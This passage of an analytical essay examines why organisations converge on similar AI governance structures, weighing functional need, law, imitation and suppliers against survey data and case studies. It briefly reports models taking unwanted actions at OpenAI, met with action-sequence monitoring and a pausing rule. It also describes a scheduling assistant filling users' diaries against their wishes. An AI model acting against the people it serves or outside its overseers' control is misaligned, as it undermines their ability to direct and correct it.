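Endacott and Leonardi argue that AI tools make organisations more alike from the inside, and their argument does not depend on settings or sales. They call the process endogenous isomorphism because the change comes from a tool within the organisation, not from an outside regulator, rival or profession. The tool takes the actions most likely to produce a result its developers chose, and the organisation may not notice the change.

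Endacott and Leonardi's example is a scheduling assistant from a company they call Time Wizards. They interviewed five of its developers and 15 users, 13 of them again six to nine months later. The developers had trained the assistant on everyone's meetings and designed it to arrange meetings as efficiently as possible. Salespeople made up a large share of its users, and people in other jobs found their diaries filling up like a salesperson's. One man who managed partnerships for the government had to block out time for his own work to stop the assistant from filling it with meetings.

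The interviews illustrate the idea but do not test it, because Endacott and Leonardi did not measure whether the users' organisations became more alike, or compare the users with similar people who arranged their own meetings. An assistant designed to fill diaries might have filled them even if it had learned from one person at a time. Endacott and Leonardi accept that critics may see only the spread of a practice here, and not the deeper process that DiMaggio and Powell described. Galang, Nylund and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Isomorphism*, go further, arguing that algorithms will come to determine the form of organisations, but their claim is also theoretical.

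Neither work is about AI oversight. AI could make oversight more alike in a simpler way if managers ask a chatbot to draft their AI policies. Thousands of managers who ask the same model would probably get policies with similar committees, risk tiers and registers. This could happen even if the model did not learn from its users, and Lanzolla and colleagues point out that many generative models do not update during use. A researcher could test this by asking managers at 60 firms to design an approval process, giving half of them a chatbot, and having judges who don't know which managers had the chatbot rate how similar the designs are.

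### Shared problems

Some organisations have too much to check, so they have to sort it. The stock exchange company Nasdaq uses AI to look for market manipulation, and the system can generate hundreds of high-risk alerts a second. Even at 100 alerts a second and one minute for each, checking them all would take 6,000 people working at once. Nasdaq would therefore have to limit close examination to some of the alerts even if it had no other organisation to copy.

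Slower work has the same problem on a smaller scale. ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found a median team size of five, down from eight a year earlier. The drop may partly reflect different people answering in the two years. But a team of five that also has to review AI will soon look for proposals it can pass quickly, and sorting proposals this way creates risk tiers, even if the team doesn't call them that.

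Organisations can come to assign named owners in the same way. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a global bank whose AI system detected fraud well, but whose staff were poorly coordinated in handling its alerts. Some alerts went to the wrong team, and others went unanswered because no team was clearly responsible for the next step. Customer service staff sometimes contacted clients about alerts that the fraud team had not checked. The bank mapped the process and gave fraud analysts the authority to close weak alerts, while another team escalated confirmed cases and customer service waited for the fraud review. Lanzolla and colleagues say this reduced delays and overload but give no figures.

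Logs also help developers correct a system's mistakes. Investigators at Nasdaq record why they judged each alert to be real or false, and developers use their conclusions to adjust the system, which would otherwise keep raising the same false alarms.

If shared problems determine the controls, the type of AI system should matter more than the type of organisation. Lanzolla and colleagues sort systems by whether they keep learning in use and by how far their decisions reach. A fixed system with a narrow task, such as credit scoring, needs clear rules and tests beforehand. A system that keeps learning also needs checks on its results afterwards, and one whose errors can spread to other systems needs controls on that spread. By this reasoning, the retailer's customer service chatbot and a bank's credit scoring model should have similar controls, while two systems in the same bank might have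 different ones. Lanzolla and colleagues support their scheme with selected examples but do not test this prediction.

One finding from the IAPP survey supports the functional explanation. For each of the main uses of AI, about half of the organisations using it that way had an AI governance committee, compared with 9% of organisations that did not use AI. Larger organisations are more likely both to use AI and to have committees of all kinds, so need may not explain the whole difference.

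Organisations that need an oversight structure don't always have one, though. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), based on more than 3,400 responses, describes limited human oversight of AI decisions and uncertainty about who would be accountable for harm. Grant Thornton's survey, as reported in Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, found that 95% of organisations did not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review, but only one in five had tested a plan for responding to AI failures. This suggests that some organisations may build controls partly for reasons other than preventing harm, since an organisation with only that aim would want to know whether its controls worked.

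A shortage of reviewers also doesn't explain why organisations allocate reviews by risk. The retailer could instead give each department ten reviews a year and let it choose which proposals to submit, or certify employees as IBM does and review fewer of their agents. None of these studies compares such alternatives with risk tiers.

### The cases side by side

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the timing and form of each structure, because few of the accounts describe where the design came from.

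| Case | Trigger | Structure | Who decides | Legal duty | Likely source of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank described by Lanzolla and colleagues | A new model for raising credit limits | Model card, independent review and audit | A model-risk unit reviews; the final approver is not named | Bank supervision, which varies by country | The validation that banks already did |
| FinCo, a financial firm | Employees' use of unapproved AI tools | A long AI policy, with regional and corporate committees | The committees, alongside legal, risk and other teams | Privacy and financial rules | Existing compliance work |
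| Duke University's health system | A plan to open Scout to thousands of staff | Security review, algorithm committee, and more evidence as use spreads | Separate offices for Scout itself; local teams or health-system governance for shared tasks | Health privacy and research rules | Clinical research, and faults that testers found |
| US Department of Agriculture | A memorandum from OMB, then an inspection | Chief AI officer, inventory and purchasing checklist | The chief AI officer or a delegate | OMB's memorandum binds the department | OMB and the inspector general |
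| Mid-sized software firm | A target of doubling output with AI | AI reviewers alongside colleagues' code review | The engineers who write and review the code | No AI-specific duty reported | Existing code review |
| OpenAI | Unwanted actions by its own models | Monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and a rule for pausing work | Safety, security and research teams | Californian and European law on safety frameworks | Its own incidents |

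Of the six organisations, only the Agriculture Department acted because of a legal deadline. The other five acted because they had a new system to launch, more work to check or a problem to fix, although legal worries also pushed FinCo to act. This suggests that shared problems mattered more than law in those five cases.

The forms these structures took suggest that organisations adapt what they already have. The bank validated its AI as a model, and the software firm reviewed AI-written changes as code. Duke started with a trial and asked for more evidence as use spread, as a hospital might with a new treatment. A shared problem seems to have created the demand for some check, but each organisation met that demand in a way it already knew. OpenAI is the exception, because its older controls had failed and it had to design new ones.

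The explanations also differ on what happens when a structure works badly. An organisation that needs the structure has to repair it, while one that wants only legitimacy can leave it alone. FinCo's board ordered a redesign, which seems to fit the functional explanation. But the board acted because of slow approvals and shadow AI, not because the committees had let a harmful system through, so it might have kept a committee that worked quickly but did not stop harmful systems.

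None of the six cases clearly supports imitation or supplier influence as the cause of similarity. This is weaker evidence against these explanations than it seems, because managers rarely tell researchers they copied a competitor, and most of these organisations built or adapted their own controls. A study of hospitals that bought their record system from Epic would probably find more supplier influence.

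### How similar the organisations really are

Some of the similarity comes from the questionnaires. The survey of 351 organisations gave every respondent the same list of six roles to mark "yes", "no" or "not sure". A hospital whose algorithm committee rejects proposals and a firm whose committee has never met would both answer "yes" to having an AI governance committee. Respondents could write in other roles, but the published regional comparison covers only the six on the list. The use of job-title searches to build the sample adds to the similarity.

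Even so, the organisations in that survey are alike mostly in what they lack. Only 93 of the 351 had a governance committee. Two organisations picked at random would have a 7% chance of both having a committee and a 54% chance of both having none. Anyone who says organisations are converging on AI committees should explain why most in this sample had none.

The choice of organisations to survey also affects how common a structure appears. ISACA (2026) reports that 38% of organisations had formal AI policies, up from 28% a year earlier. Gradient Flow's figure for AI usage policies is 75%, and 87% of the large organisations in the AAA-ICDR Institute's survey had formal principles or policies. The surveys also asked different questions, but the highest figure comes from the survey that left out smaller organisations.

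Published accounts cover some parts of the world far better than others. In the IAPP survey, 65% of organisations had their headquarters in North America, 24% in Europe, and about 1% each in Africa and South America. About 91% of Gradient Flow's respondents worked for organisations with operations in the United States. Detailed case studies mostly describe large companies in regulated industries, which have staff to write procedures and reasons to publicise them. The small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses had informal checks and no committees, which may be closer to how most organisations oversee AI.

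Small companies are less likely than medium-sized and large ones to have AI governance roles and incident plans. Gradient Flow found a role or office for AI governance at 36% of companies with up to 500 employees, 64% of medium-sized ones and 62% of those with more than 5,000. For AI incident plans, the shares were 36%, 62% and 51%. The gap between small companies and the rest will probably last, because a firm of 40 people can't spare five for a committee. Gradient Flow's figures for monitoring are less useful, because its report gives the share of small companies that monitor their AI as both 9% and 29%.

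Organisations also differ in who leads AI governance. Those with annual revenue below $100 million made up 20% of the IAPP sample but 37% of the organisations whose most senior AI governance employee reported to the chief executive. In the same report, organisations new to AI governance tended to put a top executive in charge, while more mature ones tended to choose a vice-president or senior manager. If organisations make this change as they mature, some of the new chief AI officer posts may be temporary.

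Differences between sectors are harder to measure. BSI, the British standards and certification body, writes that who is in charge of AI varies across markets and industries, and that few organisations consistently have clear owners. The preprint on 351 organisations aimed to compare sectors, but its sector table gives only the number of participating organisations. The best evidence therefore comes from individual cases. For example, the bank has an independent model-risk unit, which has no equivalent at the software firm.

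Staffing differs by region. Among organisations in the IAPP survey with 11 to 20 people working on AI governance, 91% were North American and only 4% were European, although about a quarter of the full sample was European. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that legal rules had not converged on one form either. Peru and Switzerland had only prohibitions, for example, while Nigeria had provisions on assessing and evaluating AI but no prohibitions. These rules concern general-purpose AI and fall mainly on its providers, so they are weak evidence of what a hospital or shop has to do. But the differences between them make it unlikely that similar laws explain similar committees across all these countries.

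A fairer measure of similarity would start with organisations drawn at random from business registers in several countries. Researchers would ask each one, without giving it a list of roles, to describe how it decided to use its latest AI system and who could have stopped it. Repeating the questions two years later could show whether the answers had become more alike, and whether they had converged most among organisations that shared a supplier, a profession or a type of AI system.
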